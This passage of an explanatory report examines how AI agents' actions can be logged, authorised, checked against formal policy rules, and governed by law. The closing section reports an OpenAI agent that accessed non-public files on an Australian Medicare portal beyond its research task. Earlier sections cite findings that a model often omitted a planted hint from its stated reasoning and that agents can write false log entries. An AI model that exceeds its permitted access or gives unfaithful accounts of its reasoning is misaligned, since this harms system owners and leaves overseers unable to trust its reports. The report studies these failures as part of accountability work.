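A transparency log is an append-only log, preferably run by someone other than the company. It returns a receipt proving that a given record is in the log. To keep these proofs short, the log uses a Merkle tree, which combines the records' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single root hash covers every record. In a log of about a million records, the proof for one record needs only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so auditors should compare the root hashes they receive.

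The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published SCITT, an architecture for such logs. Mih's format registers only a capsule's digest in a SCITT log, so the log's operator does not need to see the capsule's contents.

In hardware attestation, a chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip protects. An auditor can compare this hash with the hash of a reviewed program. For the invoice, attestation could show that the reviewed monitor, not a modified copy that approves everything, checked the account. It could not show that the vendor register was correct or that the reviewed monitor was free of bugs.

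To check a recorded output by rerunning the model, an auditor needs the exact model version, the complete input with every tool result, and the sampling settings. The provider may have retired that version. Even with all of these, the output may differ, because servers process requests in varying batches, which can cause small rounding differences that change which word the model outputs. A different output is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a matching output shows only that the recorded one is plausible.

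The fixed checks are much easier to repeat. If the log contains the proposed account and the register entry, anyone can compare the two and get the same answer as the monitor. Mih requires capsule verification to be deterministic for this reason, and a basic verifier needs only the record and the format's published vocabulary.

None of these techniques proves that the recorded reason was the real one. Khan and Bhuyan's citation experiments, for example, showed that adding four words could make a model cite a different source for the same answer. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a signature on an explanation would still prove only that the agent gave that explanation.

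Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, tries to get closer to the reason for an action by recording the state of the agent's memory. The proposal separates whether an action was permitted, what the agent did, and why it believed it should act. Each capsule includes a reference to the authorisation and a hash of the agent's memory. An auditor with access to that memory can then check whether the belief behind a permitted payment came from a source the system had quarantined, such as an email.

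But this shows only what the agent had available, not what influenced its decision. Rampalli also warns that a dishonest program can write false entries into even a tamper-evident log. An auditor should therefore test the agent's explanation against the recorded inputs.

### Who acted, and for whom

A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key. As Mih explains, the auditor has to establish separately that the key's holder had permission to act for the company. For the invoice, that means checking a list of authorised keys as it stood on the day of the payment.

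This gets harder when agents delegate. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log may look reasonable, and the user can't tell which agent to blame or whom to ask for a refund.

The draft calls for everyone involved to keep records. The user's software records the request, each agent records its actions and delegations, and the airline's system records the booking. A shared context travels with each request and links these records. It includes an identifier for the whole task, references to earlier events, and information about who is acting and on whose behalf. An agent's log should be stored separately from the agent, because if the agent keeps its own log, its operator can dispute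 the records when outsiders use them as proof. The draft also allows each agent's operator to keep the records and exchange copies with the other side, but this requires more trust in the operators.

Several proposals deal with the authority itself. Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, gives each agent a certificate and a signed list of what it may do. An agent can create another agent only within its own limits:

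```
allowed(child, action)     implies   allowed(parent, action)
forbidden(parent, action)  implies   forbidden(child, action)
```

In one of Larsson's examples, an agent may validate invoices but not approve payments or change supplier records. Decisions above a set amount need two approvals from different branches of the organisation. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone more senior instead of counting as approved. These limits narrow what an agent can do, but it can still misuse a permission it legitimately inherited.

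*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a protocol in which the user signs the scope of the task, its time window and a hash of the operator's instructions before the agent starts. The signed record is published in an append-only log, so the operator cannot widen the task later and claim that the user had agreed. For the invoice, the company would also need the manager's signed approval, since the clerk who starts the task has no authority to approve the amount.

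It isn't clear how much of this needs new protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, recommends applying or extending existing standards, such as the OAuth family for delegated access. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms suit a single trust domain and a few steps of delegation, but do not adequately express authority that passes from agent to agent across companies. Both can be right, because a company that pays its own invoices with its own agents needs little beyond the existing standards, while the flight booking crosses three organisations and may need more.

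### Many drafts and no agreed standard

Most of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. The drafts by Mih, by Larsson, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual submissions that no IETF working group has adopted. Mih's draft had reached its sixth revision by November 2026. Larsson's first version expired in October.

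An attempt to start formal work on audit records also failed. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group that would define common records and ways to pass audit information between systems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. Later that month, it held a session on a possible working group for agent communication, but the organisers limited the scope to agent sessions and a general framework.

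Competing formats keep appearing. For example, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. The formats also change quickly. The latest version of Mih's draft does not support capsules in earlier formats, and Rampalli wrote the July extension for a much earlier version. A company that adopts one of these formats now should keep the original data so it can recreate the records in whatever format becomes standard.

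Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticises the Model Context Protocol for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is only partly right about tracing, because the protocol's July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) documents the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that compatible software can follow a tool call from the application to the server and on to other services. But the proposal behind this change covers only the names and formats of the fields, not what to record or how to protect it.

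The criticism is stronger on logging. The same release deprecated the protocol's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year, and referred developers to general tools, such as OpenTelemetry for structured records. The Model Context Protocol also dropped its session identifiers, so auditors can no longer use them to group related calls. That makes the trace identifiers more important, but Kühlewind and Birkholz note that these would have to be extended to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. A trace can link the manager's approval to the payment without showing that she had the authority to approve it.

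### How far current systems are from this

Nian and colleagues found no existing approach that meets all five of their conditions, and only two of the approaches they reviewed protect records against tampering. Wang and colleagues likewise found little reporting of protected traces in the 71 works they surveyed. Tamper-evident records are not yet routine in research on agents, though neither review shows what companies do privately.

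*Auditable Agents* also reports measurements from three other projects. The first is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model, and only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scan is indirect evidence about record-keeping, because a tool that runs unsafe commands may still log every one of them.

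Aegis, a monitor that writes signed, hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model's response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the monitor adds almost no delay by comparison. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

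The third project tries to recover information when the logs are missing by adding a hidden statistical signal to each agent's text. An auditor with the right keys can use the signal to work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 22% to 24% on attribution by agent, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The signal must be added before anything goes wrong, and it can show which agent wrote a text but not whether a payment complied with the rules.

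### Privacy, confidentiality and storage

A complete record of an agent's work also contains all the confidential information the agent read. For the invoice, this includes bank details, prices and perhaps a manager's private remarks in an email. Mih's format therefore leaves out sensitive content, such as the model's reasoning and raw tool results, and stores only digests of it. In a dispute, the company can show the auditor one document, and the auditor can check it against its digest without seeing the others.

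A digest does not always hide the content it was computed from. If it was computed from an amount alone, a laptop can hash every amount up to a million euros, to the cent, within minutes and find the match. Rampalli recommends adding a salt, a random value that is hashed with the content. Nobody can guess the amount without the salt, but the company has to keep the salt to prove later what the entry said. If it deletes both the salt and the content, the chain remains valid, but the auditor can no longer check the entry's content.

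Records can reveal a lot even without the contents. For example, the list of sources an agent consulted may show that a company is investigating a supplier. Rampalli also warns that publishing the reason for each refusal could help an attacker find the limits of a policy. The reasons can go in a restricted record, with only a digest in the shared one.

Storage depends mostly on how much content the company keeps. In Mih's format, a capsule's identifier takes 32 bytes and a signature takes 64, so a million actions need about 96 megabytes for both. If the agent reads 400 kilobytes of text before each action and the company saves all of it, a million actions need 400 gigabytes. Much of that text repeats from one step to the next, so storing each document once and referring to it by its digest would take far less space.

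Every field that the company leaves out may make it impossible to tell whether some rule was followed. Deciding what to keep is easiest one rule at a time. The company could probably delete the agent's draft messages to the vendor after a few months, since no payment rule depends on them. It should keep the register entry, the version of the policy, and the times at which the manager gave and withdrew her approval for as long as anyone can dispute the payment.

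## Turning professional rules into checks that hold in new cases

A monitor compares fields and values, but companies write their rules in prose, for readers who can fill in what the text leaves out. Someone has to translate the prose into a check, and none of the mechanisms described so far can correct a bad translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the guarantee of its own monitor, FORGE, assumes the policy faithfully represents what the user intended. If the policy permits a harmful action, FORGE permits it too.

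### From a sentence to a check

Take the rule "Pay only on a current contract". Suppose the vendor's contract ran until 31 March, the goods arrived on 20 March, and the invoice came on 8 April. An experienced clerk would pay, because the contract was in force when the vendor delivered. Before a program can reach the same answer, someone has to make four decisions:

| Decision | A reasonable choice | How meaning gets lost |
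|---|---|---|
| What do the words mean? | "Current" means in force on the day of delivery | If the programmer takes it to mean the day of payment, the check blocks this invoice |
| Which fields hold the facts? | The start and end dates in the contract register | A contract that renews automatically may still show its first end date, and one that the company cancelled early may show a date in the future |
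| What if a field is empty? | Ask the person responsible for the contract | An empty end date may mean that the contract is open-ended or that nobody filled it in |
| What happens if the check fails? | Hold the payment and tell the clerk why | If the check rejects the invoice outright, the vendor goes unpaid for goods it delivered on time |

Mistakes about fields are easy to miss. If a rule checks for the status "expired" but the register uses "EXP", the rule never matches and nobody sees an error. Software can guess the role of each field or argument, but PACT, the monitor with a rule for each argument, got only 87.1% of the roles right.

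Empty fields cause trouble because the outcome depends on how the programmer phrases the rule. FORGE uses Datalog, a logic language from database research, which treats any fact that it cannot derive as false. Here are two versions of the contract rule:

```
Version 1:  Deny(p) :- Pay(p), Under(p, c), Expired(c).
Version 2:  Deny(p) :- Pay(p), not HasCurrentContract(p).
```

Version 1 denies a payment if it falls under a contract that has expired. If the end date is missing, the program cannot derive that the contract has expired, so it does not deny the payment. FORGE then applies a default decision, and the payment goes through if the default is to allow. Version 2 denies the payment unless the program can derive that a current contract exists, so a missing date blocks it. Both versions are fair readings of the English sentence, and they give the same result for every contract with complete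 records.

Version 2 is safer for payments, but it blocks every open-ended contract until someone records that the contract has no end date. Asking a person about missing records, as Wu and Gong suggest, would be better still.

### Policy languages and engines

Many companies keep such rules outside their applications, in a policy engine. The application sends the engine a structured description of the proposed action, the engine evaluates the rules and returns a decision, and the application has to carry that decision out. *ArGen* (2025), a framework that uses policies as training rewards, describes Open Policy Agent (OPA) as a leading open-source engine of this kind. Its language is called Rego, and alternatives include Cedar and XACML. One set of rules can serve many applications, and staff can review and test it like any other code. In Rego, the contract rule might be:

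```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "pay"
    input.contract.vendor == input.invoice.vendor
    input.contract.start <= input.invoice.delivered
    input.contract.end >= input.invoice.delivered
}
```

All four conditions must hold. If the end date is missing, the last condition has no result, so "allow" keeps its default value and the payment waits. Without the first line, OPA would return no answer. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) warn in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* that a missing answer can silently grant access, depending on how the application handles it.

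### Tools that refuse invalid entries

A company can also build its definitions into the tools that the agent uses to enter data. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field, how they may relate and which values they may take. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Cambridge, describes a way to turn an ontology into tools. A language model reads the ontology and writes functions for creating and linking entries, with checks built in. The agent can add or change entries only through these functions.

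The researchers tested this on 30 chemistry papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules made of metal and organic parts. The agent had to turn each paper into structured records. One paper says a mixture was "heated at 120 C". The agent entered the unit as "C", but the tool rejected it and returned the two permitted units. The agent then entered "degree Celsius", which the tool accepted.

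Precision is the share of the agent's entries that were right, and recall is the share of the items in the papers that it recorded correctly. F1 combines the two into one score with a maximum of 1. The last column gives the score after the researchers switched off the checks and their error messages.

| Type of record | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
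| Synthesis steps | 4,940 | 83.1% | 85.5% | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Characterisation data | 926 | 86.8% | 72.2% | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Chemicals | 675 | 100% | 58.2% | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Building units | 164 | 76.2% | 78.0% | 0.771 | 0.768 |

The checks made a large difference for synthesis steps and almost none elsewhere. Without the checks, the agent misnumbered steps, split them unnecessarily and left out required details. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counts an item only if a fixed database query can find it in the expected form.

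Even with the checks, 857 of the 5,082 entries for synthesis steps were wrong. A tool can ensure that a temperature has a valid unit, but not that the paper gives that temperature. Similarly, a tool for contract records could reject "ongoing" as an end date but would accept 31 March 2027 for a contract that ended in 2026.

The tools also enforce only the formal part of the ontology. Its plain-language comments, such as those on what counts as a separate synthesis step, go into the agent's prompt only as guidance. In a company, the register could likewise require a date, but someone would still have to judge whether a signed letter of intent is a contract.

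Generating the tools and prompts cost $5.70, and processing cost $3.35 per paper, so the method is cheap to try. Zhou and colleagues tested it in one field and did not test what happens when the ontology changes.

### Letting a language model draft the rules

Language models can also write the formal rules. Baracaldo describes one project that turns policy documents into code for checking tool calls, and another that turns the conditions for a valid health insurance claim into Prolog, a logic programming language. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a way to translate policy documents into machine-readable rules, and warns that ambiguous text can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

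Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, list the ways in which a drafted rule can run without errors and still be wrong. Besides the missing default, they found three:

- The policy forbids something, but the code contains no active rule against it.
- The code drops a qualifier such as "for their team", so the permission becomes too broad.
- The code replaces a person with a role, so a permission for "the assigned nurse" covers every nurse.

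In one test, Claude had to translate 372 access rules from English into Rego. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the rules passed every automated check, compared with 50.3% for a pipeline that first extracts the parts of each rule and compares them with a list of permitted terms. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 rules, while the pipeline accepted 206. On the 77 rules that both attempted, the pass rate was 74.0% for the single prompt and 90.9% for the pipeline.

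Rules that never became code are easy to overlook. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), an earlier paper on such a pipeline, reported that 95.3% of policies compiled, but this rate covers only the policies the tool had accepted. If the engine denies by default, each permission the tool rejects becomes a false block.

Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the pipeline derives the tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, then adjusts the test inputs to satisfy the conditions in the finished code. If the model wrongly takes "current" to mean the day of payment, the test contains the same mistake as the rule and passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to separate the tests from the rule.

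*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) instead checks each rule against the original sentence. A model fills in a fixed template with who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program compiles the template into a policy. A second program writes each rule back into English, and a separate model call checks whether the original sentence states that rule.

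The researchers tested this on 714 sentences from public software requirements. They graded the output themselves, with help from a language model but without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the sentences to be faithfully translated, though only 77.0% had no problems. The check flagged 75 sentences for a person to review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Correcting all of those would still leave five errors in the policy, three of them in rules that had lost a condition. If the contract rule lost its condition, it would become a general permission to pay.

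Comparing rules with their source sentences finds many more errors than checking their structure. Of 120 rules that named an overly broad resource, such as a patient's whole record instead of the patient's identifier, the comparison found 109 and structural tests found 11.

Rules can also lose meaning when they are loaded into a policy engine. Habib and colleagues used the Policy Machine, an engine from the US standards agency NIST that cannot check conditions. Their first version therefore granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times, although the policy text allowed them only in some circumstances. It still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because the researchers had derived those answers from the compiled rules. They recommend a stricter version that leaves conditional permissions out of the engine and has the application check them.

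The cost of drafting rules is falling. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), which turns design documents into guardrails for agents, relied on large proprietary models to extract the rules. Habib and colleagues processed all 714 sentences in about 20 minutes using open models on a single server, so a company can now extract rules without sending its policies to anyone else.

### A check that failed on new cases

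Salas tested a correctly programmed rule on cases that its author did not write. The rule was a completeness check in MATRIX, his system for tying tasks to evidence. The check lists the kinds of authoritative document that a decision requires, and if one is missing, MATRIX must escalate the case instead of deciding it. For the invoice, the list might include a signed contract.

He first tested the check on his own cases. In 12 runs with a required kind of document missing, the model never proposed escalation, and the check forced escalation every time. The model had not seen the list of requirements, so this is not evidence that it would ignore requirements it had been given. In 120 runs with complete documents, the check never escalated wrongly.

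Those 120 runs repeat only 12 different cases, which Salas added after seeing the first result. A check that wrongly escalated one in five complete cases would still make no mistakes on 12 independent cases about 7% of the time.

In the second study, separate model sessions prepared 30 packets of documents, and others judged whether each packet was complete without seeing the rule. The results were:

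| | Check blocked it | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| 23 incomplete packets | 23 | 0 |
| 7 complete packets | 7 | 0 |

Sensitivity is the share of incomplete packets that the check blocks, and specificity is the share of complete packets that it lets through. Accuracy is the share of all packets that it handles correctly:

```
sensitivity  =  23 / 23         =  100%
specificity  =   0 / 7          =    0%
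accuracy     =  (23 + 0) / 30   =   77%
```

The check was 77% accurate because it blocked every packet and 77% of the packets in the test were incomplete. It did not distinguish complete packets from incomplete ones. If only 5% had been incomplete, blocking every packet would have been 5% accurate.

There were only seven complete packets, but the check blocked all of them, which is too extreme a result to attribute to chance. Even a check that let through only 35% of complete packets would block seven in a row just 5% of the time. The reviewers were models, and they agreed on only 26 of the 30 packets, so some of the labels may be wrong, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain all seven false blocks.

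Salas then tried to repair the check by normalising the meaning of the packets' contents, and tested it on an expanded set of 40 packets. The revised check blocked all 20 incomplete packets but let through only three of the 20 complete ones, a specificity of 15%. Even this result may be optimistic, since he had already seen the original packets.

A contract check could easily fail in the same way. If its author works in a department that files a "signed contract" for every vendor, the check may block every payment in another department that files a framework agreement and separate work orders instead.

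### Testing a rule before it blocks real work

Salas recommends that whoever designs the check should not also write the policy, prepare the test cases or judge the results. For the contract rule, the legal department could define "current" and a developer could write the code. Accounts staff from another office could then choose past invoices and record the right decision for each before seeing the rule.

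The test set needs both complete and incomplete cases, because a check that blocks everything would get every incomplete case right. It should also include awkward but legitimate invoices, such as those under renewed contracts or for goods delivered just before a contract ended. A case that the developer has used to fix the rule can no longer serve as a test, and Salas calls for new cases after any such change.

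To be 95% confident that a check wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate payments, a company needs to test it on about 300 legitimate cases without a single false block. Most companies have that many old invoices. They can also run the check in the record-only mode that Kaptein and colleagues recommend and compare its results with the clerks' decisions.

The company should then work out how much reviewing the check would create. Suppose it handles 1,000 invoices a month, 50 of them lack a required document, the check catches all 50, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each held invoice:

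| Specificity | False blocks | Invoices held | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 808 | 858 | 143 hours |
| 95% | 48 | 98 | 16 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 60 | 10 hours |

At a specificity of 95%, about half of the held invoices are legitimate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a wrong payment. Salas advises setting limits on false blocks and review time before the test begins, though his own studies did not measure review time.

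### Exceptions and workarounds

Any check will block some legitimate payments, so staff need a way to approve them. The person responsible for the contract could confirm that the vendor delivered on time and approve an exception for that invoice alone. The record should include the reason, since 20 exceptions for automatically renewed contracts are good evidence that the rule uses the wrong date and should be changed instead of granting more exceptions.

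Without such a route, a strict check may protect the company less than a looser one. Each false block takes up a clerk's time and annoys a vendor, while the fraud the check prevents is mostly invisible. A clerk who knows the payment is legitimate might type a new end date into the register, upload an old contract to satisfy the check, or pay through the bank's website. The first two also corrupt records that other checks use. Once people are used to a workaround, they may use it for a payment that the check was right to stop.

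This argument is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Salas used simulated work, and neither Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy nor Habib and colleagues observed staff whose work a check had blocked. The closest evidence is Jha and colleagues' experiment on agents that ran into simulated errors, but it offers little insight into how people respond to an overly strict rule.

A company can look for workarounds by counting bank transfers that never went through the check and edits to a contract's end date made shortly before a payment under it. If either number rises after the check goes live, the company should first review the legitimate payments the check blocked.

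## Laws, standards and audits that give the requirements force

Staff can work around a check, and managers can switch it off altogether, perhaps to clear a backlog of invoices before the end of the year. A monitor binds the agent but not the people who control the monitor. A rule that binds them has to come from outside, for example from a law or a contract, and it needs four things:

- A named duty-holder. If a law requires traceable payments but doesn't say whose job that is, the company can blame its software supplier and the supplier can blame the company.
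- A record. Otherwise nobody can find out later whether the duty-holder complied.
- Someone outside the organisation who is entitled to inspect the record. A perfect log has little effect on managers who know that nobody else will read it.
- A sanction, such as a fine, damages or the loss of a contract.

A rule that lacks any of these may still influence conscientious companies, but it is advisory, like an instruction in a prompt.

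### How the instruments compare

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. Several American instruments apply only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. This was the position in November 2026:

| Instrument | Duty-holder | Record | Inspector | Sanction |
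|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Public authorities | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
| Draft logging standards | None, since use is voluntary | A common format for logs | None | None |
| NIST project on agent identity, and security guidance from six agencies | None | None required | None | None |
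| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Audit and incident reports | An independent auditor and the state | Up to 1 million dollars, then up to 3 million |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | A state register | The state | None on developers or deployers |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Reports to a board committee | An outside auditor | None |
| Supply contract | The supplier | Whatever the parties agree | The customer, if the contract allows it | Withheld fees, termination or damages |

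Of these, only the AI Act and contracts can bind a company that merely uses an agent.

### The EU AI Act's duties on logs

Four articles of the AI Act divide the work of logging between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
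| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, suspend use if the system may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents |

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging that makes the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three uses the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and monitoring the system in operation. The provider must also give the authorities access to the logs, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains.

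A company that builds its own agent on a bought model and uses it for a high-risk purpose is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both. Whether the use is high-risk depends mainly on the task. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so none of these duties would apply to the agent in the invoice example.

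The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The EU originally planned to apply the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026, and guides written before the summer of 2026 still give that date. An amending law called the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the rules.

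Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaking these duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum is 60 million euros. Giving the authorities false or misleading information can cost up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. For small companies, each maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The Act therefore meets all four conditions for high-risk systems, but the record it requires is limited. Logs must be kept for at least six months, but a vendor may dispute a payment after a year. Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, and it lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, it does not specify whether the log must include the version of the rule in force or the approval behind an action.

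Article 26 comes closest to a provenance requirement. It requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. An expired purchase order could pass that test, since it may well be relevant to the invoice.

### Draft standards for the content of logs

Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart prEN 18229-1, are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes the international standard as a set of common logging requirements and an information model that specifies how to structure the recorded events. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the European standard as intended mainly for organisations, in any sector, that put AI systems on the market or into service.

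Smith (2026) pointed out in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the international nor the European draft standard was final in June 2026. The international draft had reached its last stage before publication, while the European one had only just gone out for comment. iTeh Standards gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adopt that edition before the first high-risk rules apply.

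These standards are voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises one under the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. This gives providers a strong incentive to follow the standard, because they would otherwise have to persuade an authority that a log they designed themselves is good enough. The presumption also means that a weak standard would do lasting damage, since companies could satisfy the law with records that lack the information auditors need.

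### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The US standards agency NIST is working on ways for companies to tell which agent is acting and limit what that agent may access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project in February and drew over 600 formal responses. NIST plans to demonstrate the methods with commercially available products and then publish a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. A talk on the next steps is scheduled for 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

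Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first joint guidance from these five countries on the security of AI agents. The 30-page guidance addresses organisations that develop, deploy and operate agents, so it is relevant to far more companies than the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

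Neither document imposes a duty, but a customer can write the guidance into a contract, and an insurer can ask whether a company follows it. A court deciding whether a company was careless may also consider what six government agencies had publicly advised.

### American rules for the developers of models

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers of frontier models need an audit only if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, but all of them must report critical safety incidents, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

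The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. That duty covers the report, so the logs supporting the auditor's conclusion may not be kept as long.

According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $15 million. For the largest developers, $1 million is a far smaller share. A large developer may worry more about the published summary of a bad audit than about the fine.

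A company choosing a model can read the audit summary, but it will learn only whether the developer followed its own rules on catastrophic risk. The audit does not test whether an agent built on the model takes bank details from the right source.

California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with SB 813, a law on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. A register makes it easier to hold a careless auditor to account, but a company needs an auditor only if another law or a contract requires an audit.

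The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of control over frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to ensure their models do not hack into other systems or access them in unintended ways.

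The accord creates no legal requirement, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. It still has some value, because a company that has publicly promised an external audit will find it harder to explain the lack of one. In the United States, breaking a public promise can also count as a deceptive business practice, though a promise this general would be hard to enforce.

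### The Australian Medicare portal

A recent case shows what happens when there is no firm duty to report. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health when it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), drawing largely on the Guardian and OpenAI, gives this timeline:

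| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
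| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the access. If OpenAI discovered the access on 15 August, nobody knew about it for the first 58 days, and OpenAI then took another 26 days to tell the government. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

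A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, not the 58 days before OpenAI noticed the access. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours from discovery, which would have meant a report by about 18 August. California allows 15 days, or until about 30 August. Detecting the access sooner would have required a log of the agent's actions and someone who checked it promptly. The government's own systems also failed to detect the access, and its agencies then took 12 days to ask OpenAI a question.

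These state laws may not have required a report. California's SB 53, on which Illinois based much of its own law, limits "critical safety incidents" to cases involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. Reading files of health statistics probably would not qualify. A company that deploys agents should define reportable incidents more broadly, for example as any action outside the agent's permissions, whether or not it caused harm.

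OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, though the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting. The inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies.

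On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Accepting this recommendation creates no duty yet and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

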